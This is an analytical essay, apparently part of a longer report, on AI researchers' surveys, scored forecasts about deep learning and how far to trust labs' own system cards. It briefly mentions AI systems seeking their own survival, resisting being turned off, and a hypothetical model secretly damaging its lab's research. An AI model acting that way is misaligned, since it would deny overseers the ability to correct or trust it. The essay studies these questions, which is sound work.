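Most AI researchers don't work at a company like Anthropic, and other surveys have asked what they think. The AAAI's report on the future of AI research dates from March 2025 (Smith, 2026, *AAAI presidential panel*). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes figures from the AAAI's survey and presents its own, much larger survey, run from University College London. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the methods of the group's 2023 survey. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a poll of a small sample on arguments about safety. Several of the questions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at nearly all mental work.

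| Survey | Who replied | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI, published March 2025 | 475 members | Is "scaling up current AI approaches" likely to produce AGI? | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading venues, 15% of those contacted | How likely is it that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power? | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
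| Field, published 2025 | 111 experts, about 10% of those contacted | Do you agree that "existing ML paradigms can produce AGI"? | 27% agreed |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors, 4.3% of those contacted | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |

O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They sent 99,516 invitations and analysed 4,260 replies, or 4.3%. With a response rate this low, the results could be badly wrong if people with certain opinions were more likely to answer.

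AI Impacts took more care to avoid selection bias. It paid respondents, and its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people who fear AI would have no special reason to take part. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or a similar outcome, which is good evidence that a worried minority did not produce the result. This doesn't show that 5% is a good forecast, and AI Impacts treats such numbers as rough guesses.

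O'Donovan and colleagues cite MacKenzie and conclude that their results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the researchers closest to AI are less certain. Their evidence for this is weak. They showed that researchers disagree with one another, but each researcher could still be certain. They also had no separate sample of executives or customers, whom MacKenzie would expect to be most confident.

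O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers were more positive about AI than the British public. Among researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public in a 2023 government survey. In the United States, Stanford HAI (2026) reports that 73% of experts and 23% of the public were positive about AI's effect on jobs. But many researchers also see serious risks. In a survey by Luye Bao and others, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

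Many people dislike AI, but that alone doesn't make them opponents in MacKenzie's sense, because people can dislike a technology without doubting that it works. In June 2026, 52% of American adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that AI's growing use made them more concerned than excited, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. In a poll of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 64% feared AI would cause job losses, which suggests that they think it works.

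### Company researchers and academics

If salaries strongly affected beliefs, researchers in industry should answer differently from academics, but these surveys found mostly small differences. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a post about the University College London survey, Karanam reports that the share who worried most about existential risk, 3%, was about the same in both groups. AI Impacts found that the median probability of extinction or a similar outcome was at least 5% in both groups.

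In the University College London survey, researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as one would expect of people with a stake in the technology. But they were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7% against 4%), which fits MacKenzie's account of makers who know how much uncertainty lies behind a confident claim.

Field asked respondents to rate their agreement with statements from 1 to 5. His averages are consistent with only 14 people in industry and seven safety researchers, so they need cautious reading:

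| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The differences between academics and people in industry could easily be due to chance. Safety researchers stood out much more clearly, as the group most confident in what current methods could achieve and least confident that people could control the result. Most of them came from one Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey, so they may not be typical of safety researchers in general.

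The close agreement between academics and industry is weaker evidence against bias than it looks. Most academics in these samples are insiders too. "Industry" includes every firm that employs an AI researcher, and most of those firms do not build leading models. So a survey could find no difference between the two groups even if owning shares worth millions strongly biased the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

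### Why the answers don't fit on one scale

The surveys' findings on capability look far apart but are compatible. Three-quarters of the AAAI's respondents doubted that scaling would produce AGI, while nine-tenths of Anthropic's staff expected a Nobel-level discovery within about four years. A chemist could agree with both if she thought that an AI system would soon discover an important catalyst, that it would need new methods as well as more computing power, and that it still wouldn't be able to run a school. The AAAI asked about one route to a very broad ability, with no deadline, while Anthropic asked about a single achievement by any route, with a deadline. Anthropic also asked at least 17 months later, when AI was much more capable.

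The definition of AGI also matters. Field defined it for respondents as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Such an AI should be able to make Nobel-level discoveries, so his 27% is easier to compare with Anthropic's 91%. Even so, his respondents were judging existing methods and were given no date. O'Donovan and colleagues gave no definition when they asked whether AGI was inevitable. Just over half of their respondents said yes, but they may have had different definitions in mind.

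The safety questions are just as hard to compare, and the University College London and AI Impacts results can both be accurate. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5%. If 97 of them worry more about fraud, unemployment or propaganda, which they consider almost certain, only three will name extinction as their greatest worry. Karanam takes the 3% figure as a sign that AI researchers are not much concerned about extinction, but it may only show that they worry more about other harms. The figure also depends on how the survey team sorted the answers. They counted worries about alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and unspecified safety problems (1.6%) separately. Together with existential risk, these make up at most 11% of replies, because one reply could count in several categories.

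The same person can also have different positions on MacKenzie's graph for capability and safety. An Anthropic researcher who expects an AI system to make a Nobel-level discovery, but fears that nobody will be able to control it, belongs near the bottom for the claim "this will work" and near the top for "this is safe". A single score for her confidence in AI would hide both opinions. MacKenzie could draw one curve because his groups were all judging the accuracy of the same missiles.

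Testing the trough properly would require asking model builders, executives at the same company, customers, academics and critics the same precise question in the same month. Respondents should give a probability, so that someone barely convinced doesn't count the same as someone certain. The timing matters because opinions can change quickly. According to Park, when Morning Consult repeated its questions in September, the share of adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44% in about a month.

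### What a gap in belief can't show

Even a perfect survey would not reveal who was biased, because it would record the same gap between insiders and outsiders whether or not the insiders' evidence justified it. Suppose an outsider thinks a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 is 40% likely and a lab researcher thinks it is 90% likely. Their odds are 2 to 3 and 9 to 1, which differ by a factor of 13.5. If they would agree given the same facts, then by Bayes' rule the researcher's extra evidence must be 13.5 times as likely to appear if the discovery is coming as if it isn't. An unreleased model that had just solved a famous problem in biology might be evidence that strong, but a year of useful help with her code probably wouldn't be.

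The outsider could equally be the one who is wrong. He may never have used a good model, or he may not want to believe that a machine could soon do his job. Both could be biased, and the truth could lie outside the range between their views. Anthropic may have many optimists because optimists apply to work there, but that wouldn't make them wrong.

Field thinks that unfamiliarity explains some of the disagreement over safety. Only 21% of his respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. People who knew the term were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. People who already fear AI also have more reason to read about it.

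Field's survey also included a small experiment in which he asked respondents for their opinions before and after they read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small to show that any passage had an effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether knowledge changes minds, and only 87 people reached that part of the survey. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that explaining the argument to sceptics would change their minds, and worried researchers may be just as hard to reassure.

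## Whose forecasts about deep learning came true

Many warnings about the limits of deep learning were wrong, which gives researchers in the field a good reply to the charge that they brush warnings aside. Critics doubted that neural networks could follow a story, write long programs or prove important theorems, and networks now do all three. If a researcher dismisses ten warnings and nine of them are false, she may be judging the evidence well, and her dismissals can be explained without assuming that her salary biases her.

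### How rejection taught researchers to doubt their critics

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor thought that deep learning researchers had drawn the wrong lesson from this success. Their 2022 essay in AI as Normal Technology, *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, accepts that many of these researchers sincerely believe their predictions, and suggests that their history is part of the reason. By 1986 neural network researchers had almost all the core technical ideas, but they lacked the data and computing power to show what those ideas could do, and other methods became more prominent. They kept working for decades while sceptics told them that there were things networks couldn't do, and eventually they proved the sceptics wrong.

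Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people with that experience tend to see the next sceptic as another uninformed outsider who will soon be proved wrong. If someone warns them that no program can predict crime or job performance well, they take it as the same old complaint. They have also told one another the story of their unfair treatment so often that it seems to have created an "us-versus-them mentality".

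Bayes' rule partly supports this habit, because a critic who has raised many false alarms deserves less attention next time. But that record is useful only for judging similar warnings. A photograph of a cat contains everything a network needs to recognise the cat, whereas a job applicant's file doesn't contain the illness or the bad manager she will meet next year, and a bigger network can't find what isn't in the file. Narayanan and Kapoor reported that accuracy on such tasks was low, and that elaborate programs did little or no better than simple formulas that add up a few weighted facts about a person. Success at recognising photographs is therefore weak evidence that networks can predict crime.

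Papert had argued in the same way when he used Dreyfus's error about chess to cast doubt on Dreyfus's other warnings, one of which proved sound. The memories of researchers who were proved right are also a selected sample, because others spent the same decades defending methods that never worked and have no success to tell their students about.

Past success also gives insiders little reason to dismiss safety warnings. When a network does something critics thought impossible, people learn that networks are more powerful than expected, but not that anyone can control them. Some critics of deep learning dismissed safety warnings too. Narayanan and Kapoor called aligning a supposedly imminent AGI a "fanciful goal", partly because they thought talk of imminent AGI had lost touch with reality, a reason that is weaker now than it was in 2022.

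### Eight forecasts with deadlines

Either side can look right by choosing its own examples, so the table includes only public forecasts with a date, a deadline and an outcome that anyone could check. Of the eight, four come from critics and four from people who were building AI or running companies that built it.

The table includes forecasts whose deadlines have not passed. A forecast that AI "will not" do something by 2029 can be proved wrong before 2029 but can't be proved right until then. Excluding unresolved forecasts would count the critics' early failures but omit the forecasts that may still prove right.

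Three of the critics' forecasts come from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of deep learning. In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus replied with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, in which he predicted five things AI would still be unable to do in 2029 and offered to bet $100,000. The fourth is by Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* (2026) describes his wager with Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur.

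Musk's 2015 date for driverless cars, one of the insiders' forecasts, appears in the same letter. Marcus quotes Hinton's forecast about radiologists in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). Sam Altman made his forecast in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, and Dario Amodei made his at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
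|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, May 2022 (critic) | Tesla will not ship cars that can drive themselves anywhere ("level 5") | End of 2023 | Right |
| Marcus, May 2022 (critic) | AI will not work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen | 2029 | Open, holding so far |
| Marcus, May 2022 (critic) | AI will not turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | 2029 | Open, but close to failing |
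| Litt, March 2025 (critic) | AI will not write number theory papers, on its own, that match those in a top journal | 2030 | Conceded in August 2026 |
| Musk, 2015 (insider) | Truly self-driving cars are two years away | 2017 | Wrong, too soon |
| Hinton, 2016 (insider) | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021 | Wrong, too soon |
| Altman, March 2021 (insider) | Programs will read legal documents and give medical advice | March 2026 | Right |
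| Amodei, March 2025 (insider) | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Too soon for code in general |

Some of these scores are debatable. Altman's forecast was easy to meet, since he didn't say how good the medical advice would be. Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, but in September 2025 it was far from writing 90% of the world's. Litt conceded before anyone had met his exact terms, because he expected someone to meet them very soon.

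Requiring a clear outcome also excludes some well-known forecasts. Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025, and Marcus offered to bet $10 million against it in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. The deadline was clear, but "smarter" was too vague to judge. In *superhuman agi is not nigh*, Marcus therefore relied on lists of particular tasks, and conceded that AI might manage some of them in time.

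### Marcus's warnings without deadlines

Marcus's most influential warning also fails the rule. In *Deep Learning* (2018) he wrote that the method "may well be approaching a wall" and described ten limits. He worded most of them as facts about deep learning "thus far", such as that it needed too much data and that its answers could not be fully trusted. Later progress cannot make such statements false, but they still encouraged readers to expect trouble. He concluded that deep learning would need other techniques to reach AGI.

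He based this on a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to repeat a number, so that an input of 12 should produce an output of 12. He wrote the numbers in binary, with one unit for each digit, and trained the networks only on even numbers. They repeated some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, answering 14 for 15, for example. An even number in binary always ends in 0, so training never required the networks to switch on their last output unit. Adding units or layers didn't help.

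Marcus thought many of the ten limits followed from this one. Networks did well near their training examples and badly far from them. He knew that developers could broaden the examples, but thought this worked better for images than for language. But developers went on to train language models on enormous collections of text, so many fewer questions are far from any training example.

Some of his examples now look dated. He defined a "schmister" as a sister aged between 10 and 21, and observed that a person can use the word at once, while deep learning had no way to learn from a definition. He also asked whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Current chatbots handle both easily. Other limits remain. Developers still can't read most of a network's reasoning from its weights, and users still have to check its answers.

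By 2022 Marcus had more evidence. In March he reported in Nautilus that research on larger models suggested scaling was faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In a contest to play NetHack, a computer game that builds a new dungeon each time, a program using symbolic rules had beaten the best deep learning entry by a score of 3 to 1. A reader at the time could reasonably have found this persuasive, but the results, though real, did not show that the difficulties would last.

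Marcus is not a neutral judge, since he has spent much of his career promoting hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods and has founded AI companies. Like Minsky and Papert, he knew his rivals' method well and could improve his own reputation if it fell short.

### Limits that experts named in 2020

Like Marcus, many other experts saw limits to deep learning. In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, who studied risks from AI at Oxford and Cambridge, reported interviews with 25 experts. The experts answered questions such as "what do you believe deep learning will never be able to do?" and named more than 30 obstacles between deep learning and human-level performance. Fourteen of the 25 worked on machine learning or AI, so many of these limits came from people who knew the methods from their own work.

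| Ability missing in 2020 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Building and analysing grammatical sentences | Achieved |
| Following narratives, themes and characters in long texts | Largely achieved |
| Answering open-ended questions about images | Largely achieved |
| Finding mathematical proofs | Achieved, including proofs of famous open problems |
| Learning from small amounts of data | Mixed: models can use a new definition at once, but training takes vast amounts of text |
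| Causal reasoning | Disputed |
| Letting people interpret and adjust a network's inner workings | Only partly achieved |

The dispute over causal reasoning concerns the difference between observing something and changing it. A falling barometer is a sign of a storm, but nobody can cause a storm by pushing the needle down. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that a system which models only statistical associations cannot reliably answer questions about the effects of changing something. It adds that models which write out their reasoning are still just predicting text. The first claim is sound, but it applies only to a system limited to associations. Whether current models are limited in this way is in dispute, because their training data includes a great many descriptions of experiments, and many models can also run programs and observe the results.

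The 25 experts named what deep learning lacked at the time, and many researchers treat such gaps as problems to work on, so it would be unfair to score the experts as if they had all forecast failure. Cremer and Whittlestone treated the list in a similar way, turning each limit into a milestone. They drew arrows from each milestone to the others it would help researchers reach, then looked for the milestones with the most arrows leading out. They called these "canaries" because reaching one would warn that faster progress might follow.

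### The Riemann hypothesis

Sceptical expectations have failed most clearly in mathematics. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported that no single AI result was yet a "world-beating breakthrough". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis obtained with one of the company's unreleased models. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof runs to more than 250,000 pages. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that mathematicians verified it with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language.

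Hardly anyone, whether a critic of deep learning or not, expected this so soon. In September 2024 Marcus rebuked an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the problem. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, points out that many others were surprised too. Days before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus had a central estimate of 2035 for settling the question. A month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao, who uses AI in his own work, had suggested 2050.

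Marcus called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), but gave reasons not to read too much into it. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had guided the model for months. The work also relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over many years, and medicine and business have nothing comparable.

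Marcus's point about guidance matters for any claim that AI can do such work alone, but it applies less to the 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released in October. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company mostly gave its model a single prompt per problem. His point about checking is stronger. A model can try a proof a thousand times and use the proof checker Lean to find out which attempts fail, while a doctor may wait years to learn whether a treatment was right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also thinks the methods should carry over to anything people can definitely test. Unlike Marcus, he finds this alarming, because it includes making AI better at building AI.

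Both sides of the old argument over methods can claim the proof, because neither said in 2018 how to score a network that uses a symbolic tool. Marcus has long said that neural networks need symbolic partners, and Lean is a symbolic program, so he can count the proof as a success for hybrids. A deep learning researcher can reply that the network wrote the proof and Lean only checked it.

### Wrong about ability, timing or use

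Forecasters can be wrong about what AI will be able to do, when it will be able to do it, or how people will use it. Critics often misjudged what AI would be able to do by listing the skills that people use for a task and showing that machines lacked one of them. Litt, for example, had expected models to do mathematics in a more human way, and thought they lacked some necessary capabilities. He told Be Giant that some of these proved much easier to acquire than he expected, and that models can do without others because they are so far above human level in other respects. Dreyfus had made a similar mistake about chess, since Deep Blue won without the fringe consciousness that he thought human players relied on.

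Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows how easily people confuse what a program can do with how it is used. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and that hospitals should therefore stop training them. Marcus answered that by 2022 AI had not replaced a single radiologist. But a program could read scans better than any doctor and still replace nobody, because reading scans is only part of the job. Radiology software at the time worked mainly from images and made little or no use of a patient's written history. Hinton was too optimistic about ability, but his advice on training also assumed that hospitals would need fewer radiologists, which depends on much more than accuracy.

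Forecasts about driverless cars were wrong mainly about timing. Musk's two years ran out in 2017, and in 2022 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "we're still waiting". Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, that Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had.

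Yet the critics correctly predicted what would make the last stage hard. Marcus argued in his letter to Musk that driving systems learn common situations from plentiful data and struggle with rare ones. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody had been hurt and paused its freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that products often take five or ten years to get from a successful prototype to the mass market, and that AI researchers used to advertising and online shopping had little experience of this.

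An insider who rightly dismisses a critic's warning about what a method can do can thus still be wrong to ignore the same critic's warning about its use. An engineer who heard in 2016 that self-driving cars would never handle city traffic had good reason to disagree, but she would still have been wrong to promise investors a nationwide service by 2018.

### Too soon and too late

All three of the insiders' failed forecasts in the table were too early, and Litt's was too late. Most of this pattern follows from how the forecasts were worded, so it is weak evidence that insiders lean towards haste and critics towards "never". A forecast that something will happen by a certain date can miss only by being too early, while a forecast that it won't happen by then can miss only by being too late. Even unbiased optimists who made the first kind of forecast would miss only by being too early.

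A better test would compare how often forecasts fail with how confident the forecasters were. Litt offered odds of three to one, risking $750 to win $250. He would break even if AI had a 25% chance of success, so he presumably thought the chance was lower. Besiroglu needed only to think it was higher, so he could have accepted the bet while expecting to lose. Losing one bet therefore doesn't show that Litt judged the odds badly.

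The critics usually warned that success would take longer or need other methods, not that it would never come. Litt had thought that models would probably do high-quality mathematical research within a couple of decades. By February 2026 he had changed his mind about the speed and expected to lose his bet (Marginal Revolution, *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). Marcus wrote in 2022 that he didn't think rare events were "a literally unsolvable problem". Dreyfus came much closer to saying "never" in his claim about digital computers, and that claim failed.

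Insiders have also been too pessimistic about deep learning. In 2017 Hinton said that he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, the training method he had helped to popularise, and suggested that researchers would probably have to invent entirely new methods. Marcus cites this with approval in *Deep Learning*, but developers still train the largest models with back-propagation. François Chollet, then at Google, also said in 2017 that deep learning had reached diminishing returns for most of the problems it had transformed, such as vision and speech. A simple wish to promote deep learning would not explain why Hinton was too pessimistic about his own method a year after being too optimistic about radiology.

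### What a full archive would add

Eight forecasts are too few to compare two groups. Even if insiders were right half the time, there would be a 31% chance that they got at most one of four forecasts right. The forecasts are also not independent. Three of the critics' four come from one letter, and two of the eight concern self-driving cars. Replacing Hinton's forecast with a correct one would double the insiders' score.

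People also tend to choose famous examples, and forecasts become famous because of how they turned out. Marcus repeats Hinton's forecast about radiologists because it was wrong. In September 2025, someone at a seminar asked the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström whether a human or an AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis, and he bet on AI. He writes in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* that a vice chancellor reminded him of the bet after the proof. If he had bet on a human, the vice chancellor might never have mentioned it.

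Forecasters also can't be left to grade their own predictions. A note under *superhuman agi is not nigh* states that nearly all of Marcus's predictions since 2001 "have held true". An insider could make the same claim about herself by counting the abilities she predicted correctly and ignoring the dates she gave for them. Even honest forecasters change their terms. Two years after his letter to Musk, Marcus added that a single system would have to pass at least three of his five tests, since three separate systems would "obviously not count as general". That condition is reasonable, but he should have stated it before the bet. Häggström describes a colleague who, less than a week after the Riemann proof, said that AI lacks real creativity because it has never posed a question as good as Riemann's.

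Bets between opponents avoid some of this. In December 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, signed a joint list of tasks for AI, including writing legal briefs without invented cases and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. They ruled out some easy ways to pass, such as combining code from existing libraries. But the list also includes writing "Pulitzer-caliber" books, and two honest judges could disagree about whether a book meets that standard.

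A full archive would collect every public forecast, including forgotten ones, from chosen journals, talks and company statements over a fixed period. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* makes a start by listing published arguments that existing methods will fall short. The archive would also need an equally careful list of insiders' promises. Judges who didn't know the forecasters' names could then decide which claims came true, assessing what systems can do separately from how they are used.

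Where forecasters gave probabilities, the judges could use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 90% scores 0.81 and a forecast of 10% scores 0.01. A person who always says 50% scores 0.25. With hundreds of forecasts, the archive could show whether insiders predict abilities better than critics but dates worse. The archive could also include the surveys of researchers' expectations once their deadlines pass.

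To test the charge that insiders dismiss warnings, the archive would also have to record how they answered each one at the time. Hinton's forecast about radiology does not show what he would have said to a radiologist who told him about patients' histories. If insiders dismissed sound warnings as readily as false ones, their success would be due more to the number of false warnings than to their judgment.

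## How far to trust a lab's report on its own models

Judges can score a forecast after its deadline, but users have to decide whether to trust a new AI model when it comes out. Most of the evidence at that point comes from the system card, the company's own report on the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, is more than 200 pages long.

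The argument for discounting such a report has four premises:

1. The lab gains from a good result.
2. Interests like this bend people's judgment, even when they are sincere.
3. The lab controls which tests it runs and which results it publishes.
4. Readers can't tell on their own how large the distortion is, so they can't correct for it.

If all four are true, readers should give a reassuring report less weight than its wording suggests. But some are much stronger than others, and none is a reason to doubt bad news.

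### What a lab gains from a good result

A lab that sells a model gains if customers think the model is capable, but it also has a reason to find that the model falls just short of a threshold for dangerous abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI both compare new models with written thresholds of this kind, and crossing one can restrict the lab's own work. When OpenAI suspected that its Astra model had crossed a threshold for hacking ability, the company's rules required safeguards even for internal use, and OpenAI paused work that didn't comply.

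OpenAI and Anthropic did not always choose the verdict most convenient for them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to get that rating. The rating means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, but restricted its use in biology anyway. These cases don't show how often labs decide close cases in their own favour.

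A lab that misjudges its own model can also be the first to be harmed by it. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their research before its release, so if the model had secretly damaged their work, it would have hurt the company before it hurt any customer. The lab therefore has a strong reason to find out whether its model is causing harm, but a weaker reason to publish what it finds.

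### People misjudge their own work even without a motive

The evidence that people's interests bias their judgment comes mostly from outside AI, such as studies of agents who misvalued a company in their client's favour and of drug trials whose results favoured their sponsors. Studies of programmers show that self-reports can also be badly wrong when nobody has an obvious stake in the answer.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 programmers misjudged whether AI sped up their own work. They worked on software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut that time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval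 2% to 39%).

In April 2026 Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive a model called Mythos Preview made them, and the average answer was about fourfold. The company treated this figure with caution and estimated that its overall progress had sped up less than twofold. METR, whose assessment appears in Anthropic's September card, suspected that the fourfold figure was too high. The difference matters because one of Anthropic's danger signs is a sustained doubling in the pace of AI research caused by AI. An inflated estimate would make the model seem more dangerous as well as more useful, so a wish to pass the safety check can't explain any inflation.

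Counting output avoids faulty memory, but it doesn't measure quality. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that coding is only part of research. He calculated that coding agents had still more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher produces, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, gives a reason for caution about the quality of the code. In its data from 22,000 developers, individuals gained from AI, but review time, bugs and incidents all grew several times faster than those gains.

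Outside measurement can fail too. In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR considers these figures very weak evidence. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially after METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks. If AI saves a programmer 90% of her time on two of ten equally long tasks and nothing on the other eight, it saves her 18% overall. But if she keeps those two tasks out of the trial, METR will find no benefit.

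METR therefore thinks that AI probably sped programmers up by early 2026, and by more than it measured. Programmers who said so may have been right by then, though the same claim had been wrong a year earlier. Sceptics who still quote the 19% slowdown as a fact about current AI are also mistaken.

### Publishing only the best score

A lab can mislead readers with accurate results if it chooses which ones to publish. Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models, asks visitors to type a request and choose between answers from two anonymous models, then scores each model based on its wins and losses. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many unreleased versions in private and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

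A model's score depends partly on luck, since the visitors who happen to rate it may be easy or hard to please. Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of a model, and luck typically moves a score by 10 points in either direction. The average of the 27 scores will be about right, but the best will usually be about 20 points too high. If the company publishes only the best score, the ranking will overrate its model even though every vote was genuine.

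Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other companies' models could have ranked above one copy and below the other.

Two entries for the same model therefore ranked four places apart. Two versions that did differ scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Part of that larger gap may reflect a difference in quality. A company does nothing wrong by picking its better model, as long as it releases the one it tested, but the Arena did not guarantee that it would.

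The size of the total advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues report in one passage that testing ten versions raised the best score in their simulation by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had already questioned how the Arena treated one of Cohere's models. They disclosed this. Other companies could repeat the test with identical copies of a model.

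A lab makes similar choices when it writes a system card. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself, and kept many of its measures of how fast AI is speeding up its research out of the public report. It also stopped running its automated tests of AI research skills, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. Both decisions are defensible, since some of the measures are commercially sensitive and a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them. But they left Anthropic relying mainly on its staff's impressions, which outsiders can't check the way they could rerun a test. Its most important reason for concluding that Mythos 5.1 could not replace its researchers was that they had used it a great deal and it did not seem close to replacing them.

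### What a clean report is worth

An invented example shows how much these problems should matter. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 models are safe, so a reader who knows nothing else gives a new model an 80% chance of being safe. A lab with a stake in the result gives a clean report to 99% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones, because it misses some safety problems and explains others away. A stricter outside tester gives a clean report to 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones.

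| Report | Safe models | Unsafe models | Probability that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab finds no problem | 792 | 120 | 0.87 |
| Tester finds no problem | 760 | 40 | 0.95 |
| Lab admits a problem | 8 | 80 | 0.09 |
| Tester finds a problem | 40 | 160 | 0.20 |

A clean report from the lab raises the probability that the model is safe only from 0.8 to 0.87, while one from the tester raises it to 0.95. A report of a problem, though, is stronger evidence when it comes from the lab. The lab reports a problem in 40% of unsafe models and 1% of safe ones, a likelihood ratio of 40. The tester reports one in 80% of unsafe models and about 5% of safe ones, a ratio of 16.

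A reader who knew these rates could correct for the lab's bias exactly, but in practice nobody knows how often a lab gives an unsafe model a clean report. If the rate is 30% rather than 60%, the lab's report should raise the probability to 0.93, and if it is 90%, to only 0.81. So the premise that readers can't correct for bias on their own is largely right, because they know which way to adjust but not how far.

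Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* can help readers judge how open and verifiable system cards are. It compares an Anthropic card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but it doesn't test the models. The tests that labs quote also need checking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research group Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

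### Claims that a model can, and claims that it can't

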